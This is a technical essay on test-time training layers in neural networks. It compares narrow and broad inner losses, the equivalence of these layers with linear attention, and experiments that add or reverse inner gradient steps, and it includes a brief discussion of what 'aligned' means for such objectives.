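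A trained network may not use what its designers expect the memory to hold. Zhou and colleagues wanted their robots to watch a human demonstration, store it in fast weights and pick the object that the person had picked. The models did not consistently choose that object. Even when the demonstration was reduced to a single image, a real robot tended to pick cups in certain positions. Zhou and colleagues had limited data and computing power and leave the cause open, so it may not be the learned projections. The inner loss had been written down correctly, but reading it would not have shown whether the demonstration would affect the robot's choice.

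After training, the projections are ordinary matrices, and anyone with the weights can compute the exact key, value and step size for any token vector. They can also rule out some effects. For example, if θ_V is (1, 0), the second entry of x never affects the target.

It may still affect the memory, though. In the example above, the key is the sum of both entries. If the second entry falls from −2 to −3, the key becomes 0 and the layer writes nothing, although the target is still 3. To show that a direction in x doesn't affect a write, one has to check θ_K, θ_V and the learned vector behind the step size. This is straightforward linear algebra, and it gives a firmer result than most methods for studying trained networks. But the same information could also reach the layer in another direction of x, so information about anger, for example, could still affect the write even if an engineer proves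 that one direction associated with anger does not.

Positive claims about what the memory is for are harder to make, because the meaning of a stored number depends on how later layers use it. For example, a value projection of (−1, 0) would store −3 where (1, 0) stores 3, but the two networks would behave identically if the next matrix also had its sign reversed. Researchers therefore have to find out what the entries of x encode and what happens to them after the memory is read. This is ordinary interpretability work, although the written formula helps researchers decide where to start and which vectors to examine.

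The slow weights are frozen during use, so the same token vector always yields the same key, value and step size. Findings about these weights therefore still apply until the developer retrains the model. In higher layers, though, the token vectors depend on the earlier text, so the same word can have a different target on page 1 than on page 40, even though θ_V has not changed.

Freezing the learned parts also ends the training that made the inner task useful. If that task suits a new kind of text badly, the layer still trains its memory on that task. An operator can change the parts that designers fixed, but training fitted the learned parts to them. When Liu and colleagues tried extra inner steps in trained models, the models got worse.

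On this evidence, designers fixed the form of the loss and most of the procedure that lowers it, but training learned the target. People can change the target only indirectly, by changing the outer loss, the training data or the family of tasks from which training selects, and they must then retrain the network to find out what the new target is.

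## Comparing narrow and broad inner losses

An inner loss is broader the more it refers to. In the original TTT layer, training determines what the memory should return for each key, but designers decided that this target comes from the same token as the key. Some later designs put the tokens that follow into the target, and one drops the layer's own target and uses the whole network's next-token prediction error as the inner loss. Designers have had good reasons to broaden the loss.

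### Targets that include later tokens

The reconstruction loss, which *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* still uses in 2026, compares f(k; W) with v, where k and v both come from token t. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (2026) makes nearly the smallest possible change to this by storing the value of token t under the key of token t − 1. If the layer reads a tenant's name and then the address, it stores the address under the name. It writes only after the value has arrived, so it never uses a token to predict itself.

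Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, went further because they wanted to add test-time training to existing language models. Each block of a Transformer contains an MLP, a small network that processes one token's vector at a time. Its last step multiplies an intermediate vector z by a matrix. In-Place TTT turns this matrix, in selected blocks, into the fast weights W and freezes everything else during use. The vector z plays the part of the key, and the loss is a dot product:

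ℓ(W) = −⟨W zₜ, v̂ₜ⟩

To form the target v̂ₜ, the model mixes the embeddings of nearby tokens, including later ones, in learned proportions and multiplies the result by a learned matrix. An embedding is the vector that represents a token before any layer processes it. If the mix contained only the next token and the matrix changed nothing, the target would be the next token's embedding. As in LaCT, the model reads each chunk of text before updating the weights, and targets draw only on tokens within the chunk, so no prediction benefits from a token the model has yet to predict. At the start of a new document, the matrix returns to its pretrained values.

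Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, keep this placement and replace the target with the model's own next hidden state:

vₜ = P hₜ₊₁

Here hₜ₊₁ is the vector that enters the same MLP one position later, and P is a learned matrix. Unlike an embedding, hₜ₊₁ reflects context. The word "bank" has the same embedding in texts about rivers and texts about loans, but its hidden state can differ. The method, TTT-NTP, thus trains each adapted matrix towards what the model computed after reading the next token.

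TTT-NTP also uses one inner loss in training and another in use. Training adds up dot-product writes, chunk by chunk. In use, the method takes up to 8,192 tokens from the end of the prompt and computes in one go the change ΔW that minimizes

‖Y − (W + ΔW)X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

where the columns of X are the vectors z, the columns of Y are the targets, and the last term penalizes large changes. The method adds a scaled version of ΔW to the matrix, generates the answer and then restores the old matrix. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a one-off write without the correction for overlapping keys, the form that the training loss gives. On RULER, a benchmark that requires models to find and combine information planted in long texts, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B fell to 12.6, from 55.8 with no update at all. An auditor who read only the training code would therefore find the wrong inner loss, and a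 version of the model with that loss barely works.

### The network's own prediction error

*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* has no target inside the layer. In its method, TTT-E2E, the inner loss is the ordinary next-token loss at the end of the network:

ℓₜ(W) = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; W)

Here p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 90% gives 0.11. The gradient runs from the network's output back through the last quarter of the blocks and updates one MLP in each. The rest of the network stays fixed, including a second MLP that the designers added to each of those blocks to preserve knowledge learned in ordinary training. Attention covers roughly the latest 8,000 tokens, and the model takes one gradient step per thousand tokens.

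The next-token loss does not use keys or values, so the matrices θ_K and θ_V disappear from the fast-weight update. The outer loop uses the same loss, adjusting the slow weights to lower its average over each training sequence as the fast weights change.

*Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (Hwang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the training objective beyond a single token. The model writes short continuations at selected places in the prompt, chosen with a preference for those where it was uncertain. Reinforcement learning then rewards continuations that match the real text. At test time, the reward is the share of tokens that match exactly, and the method combines it with the usual next-token loss.

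They compared the reward with next-token training on the same prompts, using twelve long-text tasks. A LaCT model with 760 million parameters scored an average of 18.0 with the reward, 17.0 with next-token training and 16.9 with neither. DeltaNet, a model with 1.3 billion parameters and a delta-rule memory, scored 17.9, 16.5 and 17.0 in the same order. The gains are small, but they came from a loss that scores text the model has written.

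### Why designers broaden the loss

Feng and colleagues argue that same-token reconstruction suits language modelling poorly because it stores the current token, while the model has to predict the next one. Suppose "42" follows "Smith" early in a document and "Smith" appears again later. Let the embeddings be (1, 0) for "Smith" and (0, 1) for "42", let z be the same unit-length vector at both appearances of "Smith", and let the step size be 0.5. The network scores each candidate next token by the inner product of that token's embedding with the MLP's output.

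If the target is the token's own embedding, the update at the first "Smith" adds (0.5, 0) to the MLP's later output for that name. This raises the score of "Smith" by 0.5 and leaves the score of "42" unchanged. If the target is the next token's embedding, the update adds (0, 0.5) instead, which raises the score of "42" by 0.5.

Feng and colleagues prove a general version for nearly perpendicular embeddings. On average, the next-token target raises the correct token's score by at least ηc²a, where c is a minimum length for embeddings and a measures how well the two z vectors match. The reconstruction target changes the score by at most ηεa, where ε is the largest overlap between two different embeddings and is close to zero.

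The proof does not cover TTT layers as used in practice. Its reconstruction target is a raw embedding, whereas a TTT layer has learned projections and usually sits above other layers. Attention in a lower layer can copy information about "Smith" into the vector at the position of "42". From that vector, θ_K can extract the name and θ_V the number, so minimizing a same-token loss can store the pair that the later prediction needs. Experiments would have to show how well layers learn to do this.

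| Inner loss | Model | Score with updates | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value reconstruction | 760 million parameters | loss 2.818 | 2.827, Transformer without updates |
| TTT-E2E | 760 million | loss 2.805 | 2.827, the same Transformer |
| In-Place TTT | Qwen3-4B | 77.0 on RULER at 128,000 tokens | 74.8, same further training without updates |
| TTT-NTP | Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 on RULER, average up to 32,000 tokens | 55.8, the model as released |

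Lower is better for the loss and higher for RULER. The baselines differ, so the table does not rank the four methods.

The cleanest evidence for a broader loss comes from an intermediate step in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*. This experiment kept small fast-weight networks in every block and replaced only the key-value loss and its projections with next-token prediction. The language-modeling loss fell from 2.819 to 2.806, which lowered perplexity by about 1.3%. This drop of 0.013 is modest, but larger than the 0.009 that key-value updates had achieved over no updates.

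The advantage matters more on longer texts. TTT-E2E with 3 billion parameters predicted texts of up to 128,000 tokens slightly better than a Transformer with attention over the whole text. Its lead did not shrink as the texts got longer, while Mamba 2 and another recurrent design fell behind.

Some of that lead exists before the first inner step. In the first thousand tokens, the two models do the same computation with different slow weights, and TTT-E2E already predicts better. The paper suggests that TTT-E2E's slow weights need to suit only the current text because later updates will handle the rest. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) re-examined the loss curves over the first 8,000 tokens and found the same early advantage. It also objects that TTT-E2E stores about 52% more data per sequence than the Transformer at that length. The early advantage suggests that the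 inner loss may help partly through its effect on ordinary training.

The broader loss does not make a better memory for details either. When the 3-billion-parameter models had to retrieve a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens, full attention succeeded 99% of the time, a Transformer limited to the latest 8,000 tokens 7%, TTT-E2E 6%, and the key-value method 1%. Compression apparently discards details that seem irrelevant to the surrounding text.

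The evidence for looking ahead within a layer is more mixed. Feng and colleagues report gains at three model sizes between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and in a 1.7-billion-parameter model they found that removing the mix of nearby tokens hurt performance on long texts. But Ouyang and colleagues found that all four models they tried scored lower on average with In-Place TTT than as released. They trained on at most 2 billion further tokens, while Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also describe the In-Place target as a mix of hidden states, whereas Feng and colleagues use token embeddings, so they may have tested a somewhat different method.

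Another of their experiments makes it doubtful that the benefit comes from looking ahead. They trained Qwen3-4B with different targets and otherwise identical settings. At 16,000 tokens, the model scored 82.4 with the single next hidden state as the target. It scored between 68.9 and 73.3 with a learned mix of the five previous states, a mix of the five following states, or a mix from both sides. If information about the future were decisive, the mix of following states should have clearly beaten the mix of previous ones, but those two scores were close at every length. The experiment has no version with the current position's own state as the target, so it can't separate the benefit of using the next position from the benefit of using a single position instead of a mix.

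Designers can also improve the memory without broadening the inner loss. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) leaves each model's inner update unchanged and changes the outer loss, so that training also supervises later uses of what the memory holds. But researchers judge these designs by prediction and retrieval, and none of the benchmarks penalizes a broad inner loss, so a designer who follows the benchmarks will choose a broader loss if it scores better.

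### Trading a narrow loss for a fixed one

TTT-E2E shows that a model can predict better without a learned target, at least at this scale. Its designers chose almost every part of its loss, and the target is a token in the text, so an engineer can print the loss beside each word and see, for instance, that the network gave "not" a probability of 2%. A reconstruction error would show only that two learned vectors differ.

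The drawback of TTT-E2E's inner loss is that its updates have broader effects. A step on the reconstruction loss affects the output only through how the rest of the network uses the memory. In TTT-E2E, the gradient comes from the word probabilities themselves, so a small enough step makes the text the model has just read more probable. The update can also change far more of the model. In the final 760-million-parameter version, it can change 88 million parameters, compared with 18 million in the version with small networks in every block.

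Knowing the target of the inner loss isn't enough to predict what the model will learn from a step. If a user pastes in twenty pages of angry letters, the model could predict them better by learning the names in them, the layout or the tone, and any of these would lower the loss in the same way. Which of them a step mostly changes depends on the starting weights, which the outer loop learned.

A small experiment in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* shows how much the starting weights matter. The network was a Transformer without attention, so its only memory of earlier tokens came from the inner steps. Test-time training barely helped when the starting weights came from ordinary training that ignored those steps. When the outer loop had trained the starting weights for test-time training, the network predicted almost as well as one with full attention, even though the formula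 for the inner loss was the same. The inner loss of TTT-E2E is therefore closer to being fixed by designers than that of a reconstruction layer, but training still determines much of what minimizing it accomplishes.

The goals of In-Place TTT and TTT-NTP are arguably the hardest to inspect, because their losses refer to more than one token, their targets pass through learned matrices, and both methods rewrite part of a pretrained network. Designers could make the In-Place target easier to read by fixing it to the next token's embedding. But removing the learned matrix from Feng and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter model hurt results on short texts, so a model with a more readable target may perform somewhat worse.

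The TTT-E2E loss is broad only by comparison. Each of its terms scores the prediction of a single next token, and none measures a reader's reaction or anything else outside the text.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

Feng and colleagues call their target "LM-Aligned", where LM stands for language modelling. They use "aligned" much as Sun and colleagues did in 2023, for an inner task that helps the main one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use it the same way in *U-TTT*, which deals with medical images. Their network removes noise from PET scans so that patients can receive a lower dose of radioactive tracer. Its TTT layers train on a narrow dot-product loss between two learned projections of the scan's features, and the outer loop trains those projections to improve the final image.

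In this arrangement, the outer loop matches the inner task to the main one only on training scans, and it has stopped by the time a hospital uses the network. Yang and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the arrangement prevents misalignment between the two tasks. Whether the tasks still match on a new scanner has to be tested, and the result is encouraging. On two scanners absent from training, the network averaged 43.1 decibels on a measure of closeness to the full-dose image, where higher is better, compared with 42.2 for the best of five other methods. The comparison is between whole networks, so the inner loss may explain only part of the difference.

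An inner loss can be aligned in this engineering sense without contributing to AI alignment, which concerns what people intend. If a criminal trained a TTT network to write fraudulent emails, an inner loss that served the outer task perfectly would make the emails more convincing.

TTT-E2E brings the two meanings closer together than the other designs do. Its written inner objective and its outer objective both score the next token, so the mismatch that Hubinger and colleagues described largely disappears for the part of the optimization that people wrote. The rest of the network, which is learned, could still contain other objectives. Where predicting text differs from what people want, the inner objective has the same defect as the outer one, and the inner loop keeps training on it during use.

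### Judging how broad a loss is

Four properties indicate the breadth of an inner loss better than the length of its formula does: what quantities it contains, what span of text it covers, which weights it updates and where its target comes from. The TTT-E2E loss, for example, is as short as the reconstruction loss, but the probability in it depends on the whole network.

| | TTT layer | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP | TTT-E2E |
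|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the loss mention? | two vectors from one token | an MLP's output and nearby embeddings | an MLP's output and the next hidden state | the network's probability for the next token |
| Over what span? | one position | a few neighbouring positions | two adjacent positions | one token, predicted from the text before it |
| Which weights does it move? | a small model inside the layer | the last matrix of selected MLPs | the last matrix of selected MLPs | whole MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks |
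| Who supplies the target? | a learned projection | the text, through a learned mix | the model, through a learned matrix | the text, including text the model wrote |

The span in the table is that of the formula, which can be much shorter than the stretch of text that its vectors encode.

In TTT-E2E, the source of the targets can change during use. While the model reads a prompt, whoever wrote the prompt supplies the targets. Once the model has generated a full batch of a thousand tokens, it takes a gradient step on its own output. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* tested this by giving models 8,000 tokens from books and having them write 8,000 more. A separate language model assigned these continuations higher probability than those of a full-attention Transformer, and the researchers read about twenty samples, which looked reasonable. The test was limited, as they acknowledge,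 and the models had not had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

The effect of these steps depends on how the model picks its words. Suppose the model gives word A a probability of 80% and word B 20%. A step on A raises A's score in proportion to 0.2, and a step on B lowers A's score in proportion to 0.8. If the model samples words with those probabilities, A comes up four times as often as B, and the changes cancel on average. If the operator sets the model to always choose the most likely word, every step makes A more likely. The inner loss is the same in both cases, but a sampling setting elsewhere in the code determines whether the steps reinforce the model's existing tendencies.

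## Rewriting the layer without a loss

For the simplest TTT layers, an engineer can replace the inner loss in the code with a running sum and get exactly the same outputs. If removing the loss doesn't change the outputs, perhaps the layer never had a goal, and its designers only described it as having one.

### From gradient steps to a running sum

The layer without a loss is linear attention. Ordinary self-attention compares the query with every earlier key, turns the results into positive weights that add up to one (a step called the softmax), and returns the weighted average of the values. Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the inner products as weights. It can therefore replace the list of keys and values with a single matrix, the running sum of vkᵀ over all tokens so far, and multiply it by the query to get the same result. *Depth Memory* (2026) traces this kind of memory to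 Kohonen's work in 1972.

Sun and colleagues prove that a TTT layer computes the same thing under four conditions. The small model is a plain matrix, f(x) = Wx, with no normalization or shortcut. The matrix starts at zero. The step size is ½. The layer also uses batch gradient descent, which means that it computes every token's gradient at the starting weights W₀, however much it has already read. The proof takes three lines, in which each sum runs over the tokens s = 1 to t:

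∇ℓ(W₀; xₛ) = 2(W₀kₛ − vₛ)kₛᵀ = −2vₛkₛᵀ

Wₜ = W₀ − ½ Σ ∇ℓ(W₀; xₛ) = Σ vₛkₛᵀ

zₜ = Wₜqₜ = Σ vₛ(kₛᵀqₜ)

In the first line, W₀kₛ is zero because the memory starts empty, which leaves only the value. In the second, the step size cancels the factor of two. The third line is the definition of linear attention. In the contract example, where the values (0,1) and (1,0) arrive with the same key (1,0), both versions of the layer return (1,1) for that key. Sun and colleagues trained both versions, and each reached a perplexity of 15.23.

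We can't tell from the function which loss produced it. The dot-product loss with a step of 1 gives the same running sum, even when each gradient is taken at the latest weights, because its updates to a linear memory are purely additive. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) says that a single linear layer with this loss "degenerates to linear attention".

The loss alone doesn't determine which function the layer computes either. *DeltaTTT* (Li, Han et al., 2026) applies one squared-error loss to a linear memory in two ways. Taking gradients at the starting weights gives linear attention, while taking them at the current weights gives the delta rule that DeltaNet uses.

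*Test-time regression* (2025) derives a third description of linear attention, as a rough solution to a least-squares problem. The matrix that minimizes the total squared error over all pairs is (Σ vkᵀ)(Σ kkᵀ)⁻¹, when the inverse exists. If the keys are perpendicular and of length one, and there are as many of them as dimensions, the second factor is the identity and the running sum Σ vkᵀ is the exact solution. When keys overlap, the running sum can be far off. For the two contract tokens, least squares would return the average of the values, (0.5, 0.5), while linear attention returns (1, 1).

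### One step on almost any loss

Most TTT layers don't meet the four conditions. Liu and colleagues prove a more general result for small models whose last layer is linear and has no bias (an added constant). Write such a model as f(x) = Wφ(x), where φ stands for everything before the last layer. One gradient step on a loss that depends on the model's output changes the last layer to

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + gₜφₜ₋₁(kₜ)ᵀ, with gₜ = −η ∂ℓ/∂f

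and the layer then returns Wₜφₜ(qₜ). Each step therefore adds one product of two vectors to the state, as linear attention does. Liu and colleagues call φ(k), g and φ(q) the effective key, value and query. After many tokens, the last layer holds its starting weights plus the sum of all these products.

Momentum fits the same pattern. If each step carries over half of the previous update, a write adds its full amount when it happens, half that amount at the next step and a quarter at the one after. The layer still adds products, but the effective value is 1.75 times as large after three steps.

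The proof needs only the chain rule and works for any differentiable loss of this kind. This generality limits what we can learn from it about the loss, which remains in g. With the dot-product loss, g is ηv, so the loss contributes only a step size. With squared error, g is 2η(v − f(k)), which depends on what the memory already returns for that key. At a step of 0.25, the second write in the contract example has an effective value of (0.5, −0.25). Rewriting this layer as linear attention would still require computing the error at every token, even if the word "loss" no longer appeared in the code.

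Several common designs fall partly or wholly outside the result:

- The released versions of TTT-Linear and TTT-MLP apply normalization and a shortcut after the last matrix. The gradient for that matrix is still a product of two vectors, but the output is no longer a linear function of the state.
- If the inner loop also updates the earlier layers of a nonlinear small model, φ changes with every token. The effective key of token 500 then depends on the 499 updates before it, and so does the query that later reads it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the output is then no longer a simple weighted sum over the text.
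- With LaCT's rescaling of the weights, each query still reads linearly from the state, but the state is not a plain sum.
- LaCT also orthogonalizes its updates, which makes an update act about equally strongly in every direction it touches. Liu and colleagues move this operation inside a sum in their derivation, although orthogonalizing a sum does not generally give the sum of the orthogonalized parts.
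- They exclude TTT-E2E, which has no key-value loss.

A program can compute a nonlinear memory almost entirely with linear recurrences, but the gradients still have to agree with the weights they produce. *ParaTTT* starts by guessing the gradients in the hidden layers for the whole text. Given that guess, the hidden layers reduce to a form of linear attention with fading, which a processor can compute in parallel. The algorithm then uses the result to improve the guess. The true sequence of updates is a guess that this step leaves unchanged.

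The nonlinear part may also be useful. In a comparison of models with 1.3 billion parameters, ParaTTT reached a perplexity of 15.21 on Wikipedia text, against 15.42 for Mamba-2 and 15.78 for Gated DeltaNet, which combines the delta rule with fading. This small lead is only weak evidence, because each ParaTTT configuration was trained only once and the models used different amounts of computation and memory.

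### Building up from linear attention and stripping back down to it

Two sets of experiments measured how much the extra components contribute. Sun and colleagues started from linear attention and added components until they had TTT-Linear. Their models had 125 million parameters and processed 2,048 tokens at a time from the Pile, a large text collection. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

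| Sun and colleagues, building up | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Linear attention in its original form | 15.91 |
| Simplified linear attention | 15.23 |
| The equivalent TTT layer | 15.23 |
| Learned starting weights | 15.27 |
| Normalization and shortcut in the small model | 14.05 |
| New gradients every 16 tokens | 12.35 |
| Learned step sizes | 11.99 |
| Mamba's surrounding architecture | 11.09 |

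Learning the starting weights made the result slightly worse, but the later versions did not train stably without it. The last row changes the network around the layer, so it isn't evidence about the inner loop.

Liu and colleagues took a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters, removed one part after another, and retrained it after each removal on web pages selected for educational content. They then measured perplexity on books at a length of 32,000 tokens.

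| Liu and colleagues, stripping down | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| LaCT as published | 16.43 |
| Inner loop updates only the last layer | 15.93 |
| No weight normalization | 16.31 |
| Small model reduced to one linear layer | 16.23 |
| No learned step size for each token | 16.12 |
| No momentum | 15.97 |
| No orthogonalization: plain linear attention | 16.80 |

Plain linear attention was 0.37 worse than the published design and 0.87 worse than the best version. Almost all of the drop in quality came at the last step, which removes the orthogonalization. The full reduction hardly mattered on the other two tasks. Quality in generating new views of a scene fell from 25.94 to 25.73 decibels, and accuracy in classifying images rose from 79.34% to 79.54%. In the language model, the parallel form of the simplified layer processed 124.6 million tokens per second, compared with 4.3 million for the original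 layer.

The perplexities in the two tables are not comparable, because the models, training data and test texts all differ. The designs also use different losses, squared error in Sun and colleagues' work and the dot product in LaCT.

In the first table, the row for new gradients every 16 tokens matters most. That change was the first to let a write depend on what the memory already held, which is impossible with a running sum of fixed values. The large gain is fairly good evidence that designers lose something valuable when they return fully to linear attention.

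The second table complicates that conclusion. When Liu and colleagues froze the earlier layers of LaCT's small model, they removed most of the ways a write could depend on previous writes, and perplexity improved by 0.50. Li and colleagues found something similar in a LaCT-derived model with half a billion parameters. The version that computed every gradient at the starting weights averaged 37.87 on retrieving single facts from long texts, compared with 28.25 for the version that used current weights. But the whole advantage came from one of the three tests. The version with current weights did better on the other two, 28.1 to 15.8 and 11.8 to 6.95.

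Li and colleagues suspect that a nonlinear memory is hard to train in a single pass over the text. They fitted small models to fixed keys and values taken from a Transformer. After one pass, a linear memory could reach a lower error than a two-layer network, but after sixteen passes the two-layer network had the lower error when the updates were frequent enough. A TTT layer normally makes only one pass, so perhaps Sun and colleagues saw a large gain from up-to-date gradients because their memory was nearly linear.

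LaCT's windowed attention may also hide part of what the memory contributes. *ParaTTT* reports that a 340-million-parameter LaCT model without this attention had a perplexity of 463 on Wikipedia text, while the other models in the comparison scored between 25 and 27. If much of the model's predictive accuracy comes from the windowed attention, large changes to the memory may change perplexity only slightly.

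### Does the goal belong to the layer or to the description?

The average of 3, 5 and 10 is 6, which is also the number with the smallest total squared distance from those three. A spreadsheet that averages a column therefore minimizes a loss. It does this by adding and dividing, without using the formula for the loss, and few people would say that it has a goal.

Linear attention resembles the spreadsheet, and so does ordinary self-attention. Sun and colleagues prove in a second theorem that self-attention is also a TTT layer if the definition allows learners that store their training data instead of weights. The learner is then the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a standard statistical method that predicts a weighted average of the stored values. A weighted average minimizes a weighted squared error. For example, if the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the values are 3 and −2, the output is 2, which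 is the value of c that minimizes 0.8(c − 3)² + 0.2(c + 2)². If a suitable description were enough to give a layer an explicit goal, every attention layer in every Transformer would already have one, and the worries about learned objectives in Transformers would be just as strong.

Two programs with identical outputs affect users identically, so linear attention written as a TTT layer can't be safer in use than the same layer written as a running sum. Any advantage has to come from the explicit loss making it easier for people to learn about the layer or change it.

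Even a TTT layer that doesn't reduce to linear attention may run without computing the value of its loss, because a gradient step needs only the slope. Sun and colleagues' fast implementation also doesn't compute each token's gradient separately, since a few large matrix multiplications give the same outputs. Anyone who wanted to track the loss would have to add code to compute it.

The loss rules out some updates that a recurrent layer could otherwise make. Suppose that the memory returns y for some key and the target is v. A small enough gradient step on squared error moves y straight towards v, whichever v training has chosen. If an update rule instead turned the error by 90 degrees before writing it, repeated small steps on the same pair would move y in a circle around v and back to where it began. No loss on the output can produce this rule, because the loss would have to fall all the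 way round the circle and still end at its starting value.

The dot-product loss constrains much less. For a linear memory, its only constraint is that a write cannot depend on what is already stored, and training determines the rest. The statement that "the layer has an explicit goal" therefore has almost no content in this case. It has more content for squared error with up-to-date gradients, where the stored weights affect each write through the error.

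The version without a loss may be more useful for inspecting a purely additive memory. Each earlier token contributes its value multiplied by the inner product of its key with the query, so an engineer can list these contributions and see exactly how much of the layer's output came from the third sentence of a prompt, for example. With squared error, later writes partly erase earlier ones, so the engineer also has to follow each value through the later updates. A written objective can therefore make a memory harder to trace. Even in the additive case, though, the listed values are learned vectors that someone has to interpret.

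The strongest practical case for keeping the loss is that it gives designers something to change. *ATLAS* (2025) describes the inner objective as determining the type of memory and its priorities, and Sun and colleagues write that two of their improvements "would be difficult to come across without the conceptual framework of TTT". More recently, Li and colleagues replaced the single loss of a two-layer memory with two squared errors, so that each layer learned to predict the value on its own, and the average retrieval score rose to 50.47. This change would have been hard to think of if the layer were described only as a running sum. But Liu and colleagues used that description to find the simpler and faster layers in their table.

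*Modular TTT* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes the loss a component that designers can swap without deriving a new update rule by hand. In language models of 160 and 410 million parameters, squared error and the dot product performed about equally well, while the absolute difference and the square root of the mean squared error were consistently worse. Designers could therefore switch from a memory that accumulates values (dot product) to one that corrects them (squared error) by changing a setting and retraining, apparently without making predictions much worse.

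## Testing whether the model depends on the loss being minimized

Designers can compare inner losses by retraining the model with each one, but this does not show whether the model depends on the loss being minimized. To test that, researchers have to change the minimization itself by taking more inner steps than usual, taking none, or stepping in the direction that increases the loss. They can make the change in a trained model while keeping its slow weights fixed, or train a new model with the change from the start.

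The same change can ruin a finished model but do no harm if the model is retrained with it. Traffic works equally well on the left or the right, but if a country switched sides without telling its drivers, many would crash. The crashes would show that drivers rely on the rule, but not that the old side was better.

| Change | Retrained? | What a bad result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| More inner steps per write | no | the network needs the number of steps used in training |
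| Inner steps that raise the loss | no | the network relies on the direction of its updates |
| Inner steps that raise the loss | yes | training cannot work around the reversed direction |
| No inner steps | no | the network relies on what the memory takes from the text |
| Memory's current output left out of the gradient | no | the network relies on writes that correct errors |
| Stopping further from the exact minimum | yes | training cannot make up for a higher inner loss |

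### Extra steps in a finished model

Liu and colleagues added inner steps to two trained versions of LaCT without changing the slow weights. One is a language model with 760 million parameters, and the other is a model with 114 million parameters that generates new views of a scene from two pictures. They reasoned that if the layer is a memory that stores values under keys, a lower inner loss means more accurate storage, which should improve the results or at least not harm them. The extra steps lowered the inner loss, but both models got steadily worse at their tasks.

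This is weaker evidence against a memory than it seems. LaCT uses the dot-product loss, which can keep falling after the output has passed the value, so a lower loss doesn't always mean that the output is closer to the value. Even with squared error, a more accurate memory can make the network worse. After the first write in the contract example, the memory returned (0, 0.5) instead of the value (0, 1). Suppose training has made the next matrix double its input, so that the rest of the network receives the correct value, (0, 1). With a second step, the memory returns (0, 0.75) and the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, but the rest of the network now receives (0, 1.5).

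Liu and colleagues explain the result in much the same way. They say the number of steps is part of the computation that the network learned to use, so changing it after training creates a mismatch. That is plausible, but a network trained around a genuine memory would have the same mismatch. We therefore can't use the experiment to determine whether the layer is a memory.

A comparison in *ViT³* supports the mismatch explanation. Its image classifier used the extra steps during training as well, so the slow weights could adapt to them, and a few extra steps helped slightly. With the dot-product loss, accuracy was 78.9% with one pass over the keys and values, 79.1% with two and 79.2% with three. With four passes, training became unstable, and the best accuracy before it diverged was 57.0%.

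### Training with the direction reversed

In the more striking experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced gradient descent with gradient ascent, so every inner step raised the loss it was supposed to lower. They trained these models from scratch and kept using gradient ascent.

The language model trained on 100 billion tokens of web pages, and the test used 2.5 billion tokens from books. The view-generating model trained on scenes from the RealEstate10K dataset, shrunk to 128 by 128 pixels. The third model, ViTTT, an image classifier with 90 million parameters, trained for 60 passes over ImageNet.

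| | Language: perplexity (lower is better) | New views: decibels (higher is better) | Images: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Ascent gave slightly better results on two tasks and slightly worse results on the third. The table has one figure for each model and no measure of variation across repeated training runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. But ascent clearly did not seriously worsen the results. The classifier's figure reflects both ascent and descent, because the reversal affects only one branch of its small model.

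The language model predicted text just as well when its inner loop made the loss worse at every write. This seems to count against the view that the written loss is the layer's goal. Liu and colleagues take it as evidence that the layer doesn't work by memorizing keys and values.

As further evidence, they plotted the keys and queries of a trained view-generating model with t-SNE, a method that flattens long vectors into a two-dimensional picture while trying to keep similar vectors close together. The keys and queries formed separate groups in layer after layer. They argue that the network can't retrieve reliably if the small model trains on keys but is read with queries that are so different. They then used keys for reading as well as writing, and performance hardly changed. They don't say whether they retrained the models for this test. The language model's improvement from 16.43 to 16.18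 suggests that they did, since it would be surprising for this substitution to improve a model that was already trained.

Neither observation rules out a memory. In the contract example, the layer can store the address under the key (1,0) when it processes the tenant's name on page 1, then retrieve it with the same key when the name appears on page 20. One projection can be used for both writing and reading, as long as the name produces a similar key each time. LaCT's language model also reads from the memory for each token before adding that token's chunk, so a token cannot simply retrieve its own value.

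The separate groups in the plot are harder to judge. After the two writes in the contract example, the second column of the memory is still empty. A query of (1,5) is far from the key (1,0), but it returns the same answer because the empty column multiplies the query's second entry by zero. Keys and queries could therefore look very different and still work together. LaCT's small model is nonlinear, though, so unfamiliar inputs could have less predictable effects, and the objection is stronger than it would be for a linear memory.

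### Why ascent can equal descent

The dot-product loss is −⟨v, f(k)⟩. Changing the sign of v changes the sign of the loss, so a layer that does gradient ascent with −v makes exactly the same updates as one that does gradient descent with v.

In the contract example, descent with a step of 0.5 writes the address (0, 1) and the memory returns (0, 0.5). Ascent on the same value would make it return (0, −0.5). But during training, the outer loop can learn a value projection with the opposite sign, so the layer receives (0, −1) and ascent makes the memory return (0, 0.5). It can also leave the values unchanged and learn to reverse the sign when the network reads from memory. Liu and colleagues also explain their result this way, saying that the learned parts of the network compensate for the change of sign.

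Hu turned this explanation into a proposition with stated conditions, in a preprint from October 2026 with a single author. Write the small model as

f(x) = W₁h(x; Θ)

where W₁ is the last layer and Θ stands for the weights of the earlier layers. The network reads the memory through a matrix P, so it receives P f(q). Now compare a network that does ascent with a second network that does descent, starts with −W₁ in place of W₁, and reads with −P in place of P. Everything else is the same, including the keys and values.

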